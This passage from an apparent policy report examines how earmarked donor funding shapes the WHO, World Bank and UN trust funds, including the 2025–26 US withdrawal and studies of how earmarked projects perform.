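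According to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023), an analysis in *BMJ Global Health*, the Assembly decided in the early 1980s that dues could rise only with inflation, and in 1993 it removed the inflation adjustment too. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a sum frozen for 25 years loses nearly two-fifths of its value. The paper also reports that gifts had overtaken dues by the early 1990s. This shift fits Bayram and Graham's finding that states at odds with the majority tend to favour voluntary funding.

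Iwunna and colleagues examined WHO's accounts for 2010 to 2021 and found that gifts grew from 75 to 88 per cent of the money for its programmes. They sorted the gifts by how freely WHO could spend them: core gifts, thematic gifts for a broad area of health, and "specified" gifts, which are tightly earmarked and must be spent by a deadline. Specified gifts were 91 per cent of the total in 2010–11 and 89 per cent in 2020–21. Thematic money rose from $14 million to $480 million over the decade, but specified money rose from $2.6 billion to $6.2 billion.

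The 88 per cent figure somewhat overstates WHO's usual dependence on gifts, because the Covid-19 pandemic brought in about $2.2 billion more than the approved budget for 2020–21. None of the extra money went to WHO's base programmes, which cover its core mandate.

### Why the percentages disagree

Estimates of how much WHO depends on dues vary widely, mostly because people compare dues with different totals. The largest of the programme budget's four parts, the base budget, pays for the core mandate. The others pay for emergencies, polio eradication and special programmes run with other organisations. Dues go mainly to the base budget, while emergency and polio work relies on gifts.

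In 2020–21, members' dues came to $957 million. This was 12 per cent of the $8 billion WHO eventually received for its programmes, 16 per cent of the $5.84 billion budget the Assembly had approved, and 22 per cent of the base budget for 2022–23.

Think Global Health, a magazine published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts WHO's revenue in 2025 at $3.1 billion, of which 83 per cent was voluntary. *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) puts dues at 40 per cent of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27, which is probably too high. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a set of draft bills for members, implies total dues of about $689 million a year, including a 22 per cent American share that WHO does not expect to receive. Without that share, dues are about $537 million a year, or $1.07 billion over the two years, which is 26 per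 cent of the base budget.

eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* also supports the lower figure. It says that the latest rise in dues should bring in an extra $90 million a year, the amount the draft bills imply if the United States pays nothing. A share of about 40 per cent would better fit all of WHO's flexible money, including core gifts and overhead charges, than dues alone.

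| What is measured | Period | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 2025 | All revenue, $3.1 billion | 83% |
| Dues | 2025 | All revenue, $3.1 billion | 13% |
| Dues | 2024–25 | Base budget | 17% |
| Dues without the United States | 2026–27 | Base budget, $4.2 billion | 26% |
| Dues if the United States paid in full | 2026–27 | Base budget, $4.2 billion | 33% |
| Core and thematic gifts | 2025 | Gifts to the programme budget, $2.5 billion | 8% |

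Dues can pay for a quarter of the base budget even when more than four-fifths of all revenue is voluntary, because total revenue includes money for emergencies and polio, which the base budget excludes. The most important measure of donors' influence is the share of their money that WHO has broad discretion over. In 2025 this was only about $200 million, or 8 per cent, of the $2.5 billion they gave to its programmes.

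### How a budget can be 96 per cent funded and still short

WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that at the end of March 2025, WHO had or expected 96 per cent of its base budget for 2024–25, yet forecast that it would be $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff. Much of the money came with conditions that prevented WHO from using it to fill the gap.

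| Part of the base budget, 2024–25 | Approved amount | Funded, including expected gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage | $1,966 million | 108% |
| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214 million | 62% |
| Better health and well-being | $438 million | 77% |
| Management, data and support to countries | $1,350 million | 86% |

WHO had yet to assign another $383 million. The budget for universal health coverage fills first because it includes most of the work on particular diseases, which attracts the most earmarked money. Within that budget, the programme for access to essential health services had 111 per cent of its funding. The programme to reduce the number of people pushed into hardship by medical bills had 44 per cent, and only 17 per cent in Africa. Work to prepare countries for health emergencies, arguably one of the main reasons to have a world health body, was half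 funded.

A programme with more than enough money overall can still be short in some offices. Headquarters in Geneva had 172 per cent of its budget for essential health services, while the office for the Americas had 67 per cent. Officials cannot move the surplus if donors gave it for another purpose.

The Director-General can move flexible money, which was about 42 per cent of base funding. It consisted of $884 million in dues, $662 million in programme support costs and $398 million in core gifts. Programme support costs are the overhead WHO charges on donors' gifts, so about a third of its flexible money depends on earmarked money.

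Much of the flexible money is also committed in advance. WHO had spent more than $1 billion of it on its workforce by March 2025, since few donors want to pay for permanent staff. The rest does not always go to the least funded programmes. Essential health services, already over its budget, received 38 per cent of the flexible money for technical work, while the programme on medical bills received 2 per cent. WHO explains that essential services have the largest budget and are a high priority for members. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but it means that donors are not the only reason some programmes remain underfunded.

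The shortages have continued into the 2026–27 budget. By February 2026, WHO had raised about 85 per cent of its core budget, and Tedros told its Executive Board that "pockets of poverty" remained in emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance and climate, according to UN News (2026).

### The Gates Foundation

The largest private donor is the Gates Foundation, an American charity that Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded. WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) records that it gave $320.9 million that year, or 11 per cent of all gifts to the programme budget. Only the United States gave more, at $447 million. None of the foundation's money was core or thematic. About $202 million went to a category that is mainly polio work.

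The foundation also influences WHO indirectly by helping to fund Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi gave WHO another $257.8 million in 2024. This sum cannot be added to the foundation's own gifts, because governments fund Gavi as well, and Iwunna and colleagues say that tracing such indirect money would require a separate forensic study. They also found that charitable foundations' share of gifts fell from 24 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2020, so the Gates Foundation's importance has not grown steadily.

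As a private body, the foundation has no vote in the Assembly and no seat on the Executive Board, but it can still affect what WHO does through its funding. If it pays for polio work, WHO hires people to do that work. The Assembly itself resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, so the foundation's defenders can rightly say that the money serves a goal governments chose. But governments chose many goals, and the gifts have helped determine which of them WHO can afford.

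In 2017 the World Health Assembly noted "with great concern" how far WHO relied on money from the global polio programme, and asked for a plan to protect its key assets when that money ran down. The programme had paid for staff and laboratories that poor countries also used against other diseases, so eradicating polio would end their funding.

Government gifts can depend on individual preferences too. Daugirdas's 2021 law journal article *Funding Global Governance* cites a report that traced Senator Mitch McConnell's support for WHO's polio programmes to his own childhood polio. Private foundations differ from governments mainly in that they are not WHO members and do not answer to voters.

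### What donors ask for

Earmarking shows what donors pay for, but not whether they have changed WHO's judgement about health or made it less outspoken about governments' failures. There is less evidence on those questions. Iwunna and colleagues complain that very few researchers have interviewed donors and WHO officials, and their own study measures how flexible the money is rather than how it affected what staff did.

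Daugirdas gives two examples of donor conditions that go beyond choosing a project. Some governments require WHO to hire their own nationals for the work they fund. Others try to stop WHO from using their money to help countries on which they have imposed their own sanctions. Both conditions are hard to reconcile with an international staff that is supposed to serve every member.

WHO's constitution allows it to accept gifts only on conditions consistent with its aims and policies. Its lawyers screen agreements and try to remove conditions that are not. Their workload is large, as WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for programme gifts in 2021. WHO has published no list of unacceptable conditions. Its yearly accounts name each donor and the amount but do not describe the specific earmarks or other terms, so outsiders cannot tell how often the lawyers succeed.

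Daugirdas suggests that WHO's reliance on gifts may help to explain why it avoids confronting governments publicly. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks that members revised in 2005, require the Director-General to report to the Assembly on how governments are carrying them out. Many governments have done so poorly, but the reports combine the data and remove countries' names, and WHO puts its analysis of particular alleged violations on a website that the public cannot see.

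WHO's dependence on donors probably explains only part of its use of anonymous reports, which also protect countries that give it nothing. WHO needs all governments to report outbreaks promptly, and a government that expects public blame has a reason to delay. This would still be true if member states' dues covered WHO's whole budget.

### Caution towards China in 2020

The best-known accusation of this kind, made by President Trump among others, is that WHO was too deferential to China at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January 2020 and publicly praised China's openness. In private, WHO officials had been complaining that China was slow to share data, according to recordings the Associated Press obtained and reported on that June.

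Money is a weak explanation for this. China then paid about 12 per cent of WHO's dues (roughly $57 million a year) and was not among the main voluntary donors. Iwunna and colleagues found that upper middle-income countries, including China, provided 3 per cent of member states' voluntary contributions in 2020, although they earned 27 per cent of the world's income. Even in 2024, China gave only $2.5 million in voluntary contributions to the programme budget. If funding had determined WHO's position, WHO would have sided with the United States, its largest funder over the previous decade, which wanted a harder line and suspended its funding in April 2020.

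Hope of future Chinese gifts could still have influenced WHO's praise of China. China pledged $50 million to WHO in March and April 2020, and in May Xi Jinping promised $2 billion over two years for the wider pandemic response. But these promises came after the praise, and most of the larger sum was not for WHO.

Access to China explains more. WHO cannot enter a country without its government's consent, and in January 2020 China held nearly all the patients and virus samples. China allowed an international team in during February. WHO's experience during the 2003 SARS epidemic supports this explanation. Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland criticised China for its secrecy and pleaded with it to "let us in as soon as possible" next time. As Daugirdas notes, she was also in the last months of her term, so she had less to lose.

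If the need for access explains WHO's caution toward China, WHO should have become more critical when China refused access, and that is roughly what happened. In January 2021 Tedros said he was very disappointed that China had not finished arranging entry for a team studying the origins of the virus, and in March he said the team had struggled to get raw data. In June 2025, a month after China promised WHO much more money, a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not shared information it had requested, and Tedros again called on China to release it.

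Politics may also have played a part. China can rally other governments in an Assembly where each has one vote, and a Director-General needs their votes for a second term. Scientists were also uncertain about the virus in early 2020. A change in WHO's funding would not remove these factors or the need for access.

### Ceilings, and rules for private donors

WHO has tried several times to regain control over how it spends gifts. From about 2004 it invited core contributions, which the Director-General could use to fill gaps, but these made up only 4 per cent of gifts in 2016–17. Staff then began asking donors to loosen their earmarks rather than drop them.

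The Assembly made a larger change in 2013, when it began to approve the whole budget. Until then it had approved only the part that dues paid for, leaving the rest to donors and staff. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, suggested the change, arguing that the old practice let "resources drive priorities". The Assembly also set ceilings on the total WHO could collect and on each of six areas of work, and gave the Director-General more freedom to move dues into areas that donors neglected.

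A budget ceiling limits how much donors can give to a programme they favour, but it can't make them fund the others. If members approve 50 each for vaccines and preparedness, and donors offer 70 and 20, vaccines get 50 and preparedness still gets only 20, so WHO receives 70 instead of 90. The large funding differences between programmes in 2025 suggest that having members approve the whole budget has improved their oversight more than it has changed donors' choices.

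In 2016 the Assembly adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which governs WHO's dealings with companies, charitable foundations, campaign groups and universities. It forbids WHO to accept money from private-sector entities for its normative work, such as setting health standards, so a drug company may not pay for a guideline that could recommend its product. But companies were already minor donors. The for-profit sector gave 3 per cent of gifts in 2016 and 1 per cent in 2020, and the fall may have had causes other than the framework.

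The framework treats charitable foundations separately from private-sector entities, so this ban does not cover the Gates Foundation. Daugirdas points to a wider gap, since no equivalent rule covers member states. A government may want to protect a domestic industry as much as a company wants to protect its sales. WHO officials handle the risk case by case and try to find more than one donor for each piece of normative work.

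### Raising the dues again

In 2022 members agreed to end the long freeze on dues and raise them in steps, so that they would cover half of the base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. Measured against the 2022–23 base budget, this meant an increase from $957 million to $2.18 billion.

Some experts had wanted dues to cover more. An independent panel on the pandemic recommended two-thirds, and M'ikanatha and Welliver, in *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (2021), proposed at least 70 per cent of all WHO's financing. Iwunna and colleagues argue that reformers concentrated on dues without asking why donors prefer to earmark, so the pressure to earmark will continue. Interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff, which they cite from earlier research, suggest that donors want concrete, measurable results. Higher dues give WHO more money that is not earmarked, but they do not change that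 preference.

The Assembly approved the first rise, of 20 per cent, for the 2024–25 budget. It approved another 20 per cent in May 2025, without a formal objection, while many governments were cutting their aid budgets. Anderson reports that Germany's delegate called the increase the best vaccination against WHO's main financial risk, "its dependency on a very few donors". Tedros later told the Executive Board that WHO would have been far worse off without the increases.

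Some members have been late in paying the higher dues. Think Global Health reports that unpaid dues rose to $184 million, and that the United States owed three-quarters of what was unpaid for 2025. Another 46 members did not pay that year's dues on time.

### The American exit

President Trump gave notice on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO in a year. WHO lost money almost at once. The administration ended several agreements early, which cancelled $259 million in unspent gifts. WHO also stopped expecting American dues and cut its forecast of total dues for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. The two losses together came to about $520 million.

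WHO responded by limiting travel, freezing some purchases and leaving retiring staff's posts empty, which it expected to save $148 million in 2025. It then cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to WHO (2025). The loss of American money accounts for a little over half of this cut. The United States would have owed about $303 million in dues over the two years and given roughly $340 million more in specified gifts at its 2024 rate. Lower giving by other governments probably accounts for much of the rest.

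WHO's staff fell 9.4 per cent, to 8,569, by December 2025. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, reports that the reduction was expected to reach nearly a quarter by mid-2026. By 13 March, 2,507 people had left, 1,232 of them because WHO had abolished their posts. Headquarters went from 67 departments to 36. WHO gave up direct scientific leadership of some clinical trials, including tuberculosis trials, and moved some surveillance work to Germany.

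Donors had left the emergency programme short of money before the exit, and it was still short afterwards. In May 2026 WHO was fighting a serious Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which pays for the first days of a response, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. WHO lacked $420 million, or 10 per cent, of its base budget and another $553 million for emergencies. Together these gaps were about 15 per cent of the $6.2 billion programme budget, the figure given in *WHA79*, a European Union statement to the Assembly. In it, the EU's governments also accepted that they are partly responsible for the balance between earmarked and flexible money.

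It is unclear whether the United States has legally left WHO. WHO's constitution does not provide for withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year. Tedros said in April 2026 that the United States had paid none of its arrears, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026).

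In May a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the United States had still not paid about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* describes a precedent that may make this less threatening. Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, and WHO treated them as inactive members. When they returned some years later, the Assembly let them pay only a fraction of what they owed.

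### Who pays now

WHO no longer risks losing American money, but it depends more on its remaining donors. If the United States had given nothing in 2024 and other donors had given the same amounts, the Gates Foundation's share of gifts would have been 13 per cent instead of 11. Gifts that the Director-General can spend freely are far more concentrated. Britain provided $189.3 million of the $277.3 million in WHO's core account that year, or 68 per cent, so one British budget decision could remove most of this flexible money.

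Germany was WHO's most important government backer after the American announcement, but by May 2026 it had halved its contribution. Tedros wore a German flag pin as he appealed to Germany, before the whole Assembly, to restore the money.

China now pays more in dues than any other member. Its bill was set to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, partly because its share under WHO's scale of assessments rose from 15 to 20 per cent. Without the American share, China owes about 26 per cent of the dues WHO expects to collect. China's dues are still less than 7 per cent of the base budget, and China cannot lawfully earmark them.

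China also promised WHO $500 million over five years. Anderson found it unclear whether this included the increase in China's dues, but it appears that it did. The promise comes to $100 million a year, but he reports only $50 million a year as an addition to WHO's budget. The increase in dues is almost exactly $50 million a year, which would account for the rest.

Dividing the missing American dues among the other members would have raised each of their bills by a further 28 per cent, and WHO chose not to do so. That choice made the second increase easier to pass but set back the plan to fund half of the base budget from dues. Two rises of 20 per cent should have increased dues by 44 per cent, but without the United States, WHO can expect only 12 per cent more than the $957 million it was owed before the rises.

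Two more rises of the same size would bring dues to about $1.55 billion by 2030–31, or 37 per cent of a $4.2 billion base budget. If American dues were included, the share would be 47 per cent. To reach 50 per cent without American dues, members would have to accept steeper increases or an even smaller budget, since cutting programmes funded by donations also raises the share covered by dues. WHO planned to present the next increase to its regional committees in the autumn of 2026, and the Assembly is due to decide on it in May 2027.

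## Trust funds at the World Bank and the United Nations

WHO negotiates most of its earmarked gifts one at a time. The World Bank, which lends and gives money to poorer countries, and many UN agencies keep donors' earmarked money in trust funds. Because each fund has its own agreement and often its own committee, donors can use the fund to pay for work that the organization's governing body would not have chosen or would have taken years to approve.

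### From the agreement to the project

A trust fund at the Bank begins with a contract called an administration agreement. It covers the fund's purpose, the activities it may pay for, the donors' role in running it and the date when spending must end. At this stage, the Bank turns down contributions that restrict contracts to firms from particular countries or leave the Bank too little authority over the spending, according to its guide for donors (World Bank, 2023).

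In the Bank's larger pooled funds, donors sit on a partnership council, which the Bank chairs. The council reviews progress and gives strategic guidance. Bank staff then choose projects and recipients within a work programme and budget that reflect this guidance. Recipients, mostly governments, carry out most of the work and accounted for 94 per cent of trust fund spending in the year to June 2023. Bank staff spent the rest on research, advice and project preparation.

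CIWA, a Bank programme for cooperation over shared rivers in Africa, shows how donors' pledges become funding commitments. Its donors pay their pledges on an agreed schedule, and had deposited $172.2 million by the time of its 2025 report. An advisory committee endorses broad themes, and the programme had allocated $181.4 million to work within them. Allocations can exceed deposits because donors have yet to pay some of their pledges. Staff then prepare a funding request with the recipient, and the Bank checks it against its technical, legal and financial rules before committing the money. CIWA's *Financial Information* puts these commitments at $151.0 million.

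The Bank's board of executive directors, who represent its member states, approves the general policy on trust funds and the Bank's ordinary loans, including those that a trust fund tops up. But the board does not control the projects that trust funds pay for, as Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024) explain in *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*. Staff answer directly to the donors for those projects.

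Formally, a donor to a pooled fund cannot tie its money to one project. It may state a non-binding preference for a theme or region in a cover letter, but it may not attach a percentage to that preference or name countries to avoid. The Bank has been less strict in practice. *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* (Reinsberg, 2017) drew on 75 interviews with donors and Bank staff in the summer of 2013. Staff said they usually tried to satisfy donors' preferences, and one manager described asking donors for lists of countries to help or leave out. The ban on naming countries to avoid may have been introduced later.

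The Bank also holds money for funds that it does not run, which it calls financial intermediary funds. The best known is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. An independent governing body decides what such a fund will pay for and who will do the work, and the Bank invests the money and pays it out as instructed. For many of these funds, the Bank may also apply alongside other applicants to carry out projects.

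Pooled funds at the UN also separate the jobs of holding money, choosing projects and spending. The Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office holds the money. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office as the UN's centre of expertise on funds shared between agencies. A steering committee picks the projects. It usually consists of donors and UN agencies, often with the recipient government. The agencies then spend the money under their own procedures.

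| Kind of fund | Who sets priorities | Who picks projects | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-donor fund at the Bank | The donor and the Bank, in their agreement | Bank staff, though a few donors vet proposals | Mostly recipient governments |
| Pooled fund at the Bank | The donors' council, chaired by the Bank | Bank staff | Mostly recipient governments |
| Fund the Bank holds for others | An independent governing body | The same body | Development banks, UN agencies and others |
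| Pooled fund at the UN | A steering committee | The same committee | UN agencies |

### Number and size

At the end of June 2024, the World Bank managed 67 large pooled funds, known as umbrella programmes, and 229 standalone funds (World Bank, *Trust Fund Annual Report 2024*, 2024). Four years earlier it had 486 standalone funds. Maitreyi Das, the head of the Bank's trust fund department, said that the Bank found so many funds hard to keep track of and that it now refuses more requests for new ones (Edwards, *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?*, 2023).

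More than 100 donors paid $7.2 billion into the World Bank Group's trust funds in the year to June 2024. The funds paid out $10.1 billion and held $18.9 billion at the end of the year. Over half of the spending went to Ukraine, so the total reflects the war more than donors' normal habits. In the five years before Russia's full-scale invasion had much effect on the figures, the funds paid out about $4 billion a year. The Bank's ordinary loans and grants have recently averaged $50.6 billion a year.

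The 26 funds that the Bank holds for others are larger. They took in $10.6 billion in the same year and held $37.2 billion when it ended. Only about a tenth of what they pay out goes to the World Bank Group's own projects.

Trust funds account for a modest part of the Bank's lending, but between 2020 and 2024 they helped pay for 64 per cent of its studies and advisory work. Donors therefore have more opportunity to influence what the Bank studies and recommends than their share of its total spending would suggest.

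### How the UN came to accept earmarks

The UN's early development programmes, the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance and the Special Fund, relied on voluntary contributions but did not let donors earmark them. Graham traces the start of earmarking to the 1960s, when countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra money for particular purposes and the UN changed its rules to accept it. In the mid-1960s, for example, the Netherlands and other donors gave the UN Development Programme money for special industrial services.

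These donors wanted the UN to do more, and meant their earmarked gifts to supplement general ones. They were not trying to take control of the budget from the other members. Few governments had reason to object to a rule that brought in extra money for work they approved of. But the rule did not require donors to keep up their general gifts, and it applied to every later donor, whatever its reasons for giving.

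Earmarking became dominant about 40 years later. In 2021, donors earmarked 61 per cent of the UN's $60 billion in funding, and nearly 80 per cent of the money for its development and relief work. By then, according to Graham, they were using earmarks to replace general funding and to constrain the UN's work. Small rule changes that nobody had much reason to oppose had roughly the same effect as moving most spending decisions from the members to individual donors, which would almost certainly have failed as a formal proposal.

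Core funding has shrunk as a share of contributions to international development bodies, but donors have not, on the whole, cut it to pay for earmarks. Between 1990 and 2020, core contributions from rich countries stayed roughly level after inflation, while earmarked money rose from almost nothing to about half the total. Much of that growth probably came from aid that governments would otherwise have spent themselves. In 2011 the Bank's internal evaluators found that trust fund money came out of existing aid budgets and did not add to them.

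In 2018 UN members adopted a Funding Compact, in which donors promised more flexible money and agencies promised to be more open and efficient. The core share of voluntary funding has since fallen. Graham expects that any shift back towards core funding would probably reduce the total, because governments value earmarked gifts as an alternative to running their own aid projects.

The Bank's first trust fund dates from 1960, when several donors pooled money for irrigation and dams in the Indus basin in Pakistan. Trust funds remained marginal at the Bank for three decades. In the 1990s the United States pressed for reforms by withholding large sums from the part of the Bank that helps the poorest countries, and other donors set up a trust fund to cover the gap. The fund protected the Bank from its largest contributor by giving the other donors a separate pot of money. By the end of the decade,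 donors had learned to use such funds to increase their own influence.

### Why donors want them

Small donors have few votes on the Bank's board and little to threaten it with, but they can offer staff extra money to work on something new. The Nordic countries set up a fund to get the Bank to take up human rights, which the board eventually approved. The Netherlands used a partnership fund to promote subjects the Bank had neglected and a stronger focus on measurable results. It closed the fund in 2012, arguing that the Bank had adopted these aims.

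Reinsberg found that this motive was strongest among medium-sized and newer donors. The American executive director doubted that the United States used trust funds to steer the Bank, noting that the largest shareholder had other ways to influence it. One experienced official disagreed and called the United States "the worst abuser". Such interviews record what people believe about influence, and both interviewees had reasons to slant their answers. The general pattern is still plausible, because a country that can already influence the board has less need for a separate fund.

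Some donors also wanted to escape the Bank's procedures. One official blamed the Bank's arrogance towards its partners for the spread of funds with independent boards. Others complained of rigid rules and secretive project approval. Donors set up the Global Environment Facility outside the Bank's control partly because the Bank had a poor environmental record. They later gave a global education fund its own governance so that it could spend more in badly governed countries than the Bank's rules allowed.

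Governments also have domestic reasons to earmark money. A minister can tell parliament which schools an earmarked contribution paid for, but cannot do that with a core contribution. After the 2008 financial crisis, when aid budgets came under pressure, Bank staff noticed donors checking trust fund spending more closely.

Donors' influence has limits. The Bank's lawyers said that it refused funds whose conditions broke its operating rules, including funds tied to an American approach to HIV prevention. Senior managers insisted that donors did not help choose projects. Staff who ran the programmes were less sure. One gave the hypothetical example of a committee choosing between projects in Uganda and Panama. If the donors knew Uganda better, they would ask harder questions about Panama, so the Uganda project would be more likely to get the money even if no donor demanded it.

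The most contentious cases involved research. In the year to June 2013, Britain paid for nearly all the work on the *World Development Report*, the Bank's main annual study, and the board argued heatedly about this. Staff said that several donors, including Sweden, Britain, Norway and the European Commission, sometimes wanted to approve reports, and one manager complained that donors asked to comment on results before publication. Such donor involvement would be a serious weakness in an AI enforcer, which would mainly produce findings about companies and governments, including some of its own donors.

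### Why the Bank's own staff want them

Donors needed willing partners inside the Bank to create so many funds. Reinsberg (2017), in *Organizational reform and the rise of trust funds*, examines funds that one part of the Bank raises and another part spends. The Bank had almost none of these in 1999, 40 by 2005, and 110 by 2010. In 2010 they made more than 2,000 grants.

The sudden growth followed a reorganisation in 1997. Until then, the Bank's technical specialists in fields such as health and water had controlled their own budgets. The reform gave that money to the directors in charge of individual countries, so that projects would better fit what each country wanted. A water specialist now had to persuade a country director to pay for water projects. If the director preferred roads, the specialist had no budget and might lose their job.

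The same reform created headquarters units for each technical field. Their staff knew the officials in donor capitals who cared about that field and began raising large global funds from them. The units passed the money to the specialists, who could then do their work without a country director's budget. This fundraising was well timed, because aid for global purposes from the ten largest trust fund donors more than doubled between 1997 and 2000.

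Country directors tolerated this because they were also short of money. They had to pay for more environmental and social checks, for work in countries recovering from war, and for moving offices out of Washington. No country directors were based abroad in 1996, but three-quarters were by 2005. Trust funds could pay for preparing projects, which the Bank's administrative budget otherwise had to cover. Staff told the Bank's evaluators that some units would be "out of business without trust funds".

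Reinsberg considers whether donors had instead designed these funds to control the Bank's country offices. If they had, direct gifts to those offices should have stopped, but they kept growing, so the internal explanation fits the evidence better. That explanation also means the Bank cannot be treated as a single agent, because its specialists and country directors wanted different things and donors' money strengthened one side.

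However, some of the work did little for the countries concerned. One official described a study that added to a global programme's knowledge but had no practical value for the country it covered. A manager told the evaluators that funds for carbon trading had become "an operational mess". Country directors also had less reason to check the quality of work they had not chosen.

Donors are still partly responsible for this outcome. Large contributors had threatened to withhold core money unless the Bank reorganised, and that threat helped bring about the reform that led its specialists to seek trust funds.

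### "Trojan multilateralism"

In 2013, the political scientists Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods warned of "Trojan multilateralism", the best-known name for the critics' case. Such funding looks multilateral because it passes through an international body, but it serves the priorities of the donors who control it. In Reinsberg's summary of their argument, donors felt that they could not make bodies such as WHO do what they wanted, so they put money into new funds with narrower purposes, and WHO then had to respond to those funds. The danger is that bodies in which every country has a voice lose influence to funds in which donors have most of the votes.

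The charge fits the Global Fund and similar bodies better than it fits trust funds inside the Bank, which staff often proposed themselves. Donors also may not always have been reacting to disobedient officials. In the Bank's case, Reinsberg places more of the blame on members that demanded new work without paying for it through the ordinary budget.

Defenders of pooled funds reply that the funds get urgent work done. The Bank normally lends only to member governments, and it cannot lend to some of them because they have unpaid debts or because a coup has interrupted relations. A trust fund can still pay for work in those countries, as in Sudan after its 2021 coup. Afghanistan received about $500 million through its fund in the year to June 2024. Over the previous five years, 83 per cent of the money that the Bank's trust funds gave to recipients went to places affected by conflict or fragility.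 If the board had needed to agree on each case, some of these places might have gone without help.

The Pandemic Fund is the usual example of how quickly a trust fund can be set up at the World Bank. The G20 governments wanted it to finance preparation for future outbreaks, and it was running in 2022 because the Bank could supply the lawyers, accountants and investment managers. By September 2023, donors had pledged $2 billion. China, India and South Africa are among them. Richer and poorer countries have equal representation on the fund's governing board, which addresses part of Sridhar and Woods's objection. Anyone designing the Global Fund for AI that a UN advisory body has proposed would face the same choice about who sits on the board.

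The Pandemic Fund was set up quickly but has spent slowly. By the end of June 2025, it had paid out $286 million, including $225 million for projects, and still held $1.6 billion, according to World Bank (2025). The payments amounted to about 15 per cent of the money it had received. Some delay is normal, because preparing laboratories and training staff takes years, and the fund had already set aside about $640 million of what it held. But three years after its launch, it had not yet decided how to use the other $975 million.

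Other funds stayed too small to be useful. Edwards describes one that donors launched in 2012 to help Arab countries after the 2011 uprisings. It raised about $250 million and could afford only small advisory projects. Philippe Le Houérou, a former head of the Bank's private-sector arm, counted more than 80 active climate funds and argued that heavy earmarking prevents anyone from moving money to where it is most needed.

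Hosting can also lead to disputes over cost. The global education fund considered leaving the Bank after the Bank raised its charge for staff benefits from 50 to 75 per cent of salaries, which added $2.5 million to the fund's bill. The Bank later agreed to cap its fees.

### Do earmarked projects turn out worse?

Donors often defend earmarks as a way to get value for money. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, tested this claim on 7,571 projects that five organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. They expected earmarked projects to do worse, because raising money and writing reports for donors takes staff time away from the projects.

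Each organisation's evaluators had rated how well its staff designed and supervised each project, and the study converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6. It counted a project as earmarked if earmarked money paid for any part of it. The comparison allowed for differences between countries, economic sectors and years. At the World Bank, which supplied more than four-fifths of the sample, earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower than other projects, equivalent to marking seven in every hundred earmarked projects down by one grade.

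Earmarking might not cause the lower ratings, because donors might have diplomatic reasons to earmark money for projects that are already weak. To address this, the study used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a project has earmarked money but should not otherwise affect its rating. The Bank used 17 types of loan, and donors liked some more than others, so the study used the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type in the same year to predict which projects would have earmarks. With this method, the gap in ratings grew to 0.47 points.

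The study also had data on the Bank's yearly spending to supervise about 3,000 projects. Earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as similar projects with only core funding. The instrumental-variable estimate is much less believable, because it implies that earmarked projects cost about 21 times as much and is only weakly significant. This is also a reason to be cautious about the 0.47 figure, which comes from the same method.

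Results varied between organisations:

| Organisation | Projects | Difference in rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | +0.20 | No |

(The published counts for the five organisations add up to slightly fewer than 7,571.)

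There was no significant effect at three of the five, though a sample of 14 projects was probably too small to show one. The effect also disappeared when the outcome measured was whether projects had achieved their goals instead of how well staff had done their jobs. Heinzel and colleagues suggest that the Bank may make up for the extra burden by spending more on supervision in investment projects, where staff have time to correct problems.

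In a later study, Heinzel and Reinsberg divided the world into 50-by-50-kilometre squares and compared economic output in squares with and without World Bank projects aimed at growth, from 1995 to 2014. Projects with only core funding raised local output by 3 to 10.3 per cent, depending on the method. Projects with trust fund money raised it by 1.6 to 5.5 per cent, about half as much. This is stronger evidence against earmarking than the ratings are, although it covers only one goal and one organisation.

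Both studies measure performance, not whether the organisations obeyed their donors. An earmarked project could follow a donor's wishes exactly and earn a high rating, or it could ignore them and fail. The results do show that the reports and checks donors require for control take up staff time. In an inspectorate funded this way, inspectors would similarly spend part of each month reporting to separate donors instead of visiting sites.

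### The same rules under different governments

The donors that first asked for earmarks in the 1960s wanted a more active UN. Research from 2026 on far-right governments, summarised by Global Observatory, shows how donors with other aims can use the same rules. Far-right parties now lead or are junior partners in about a third of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

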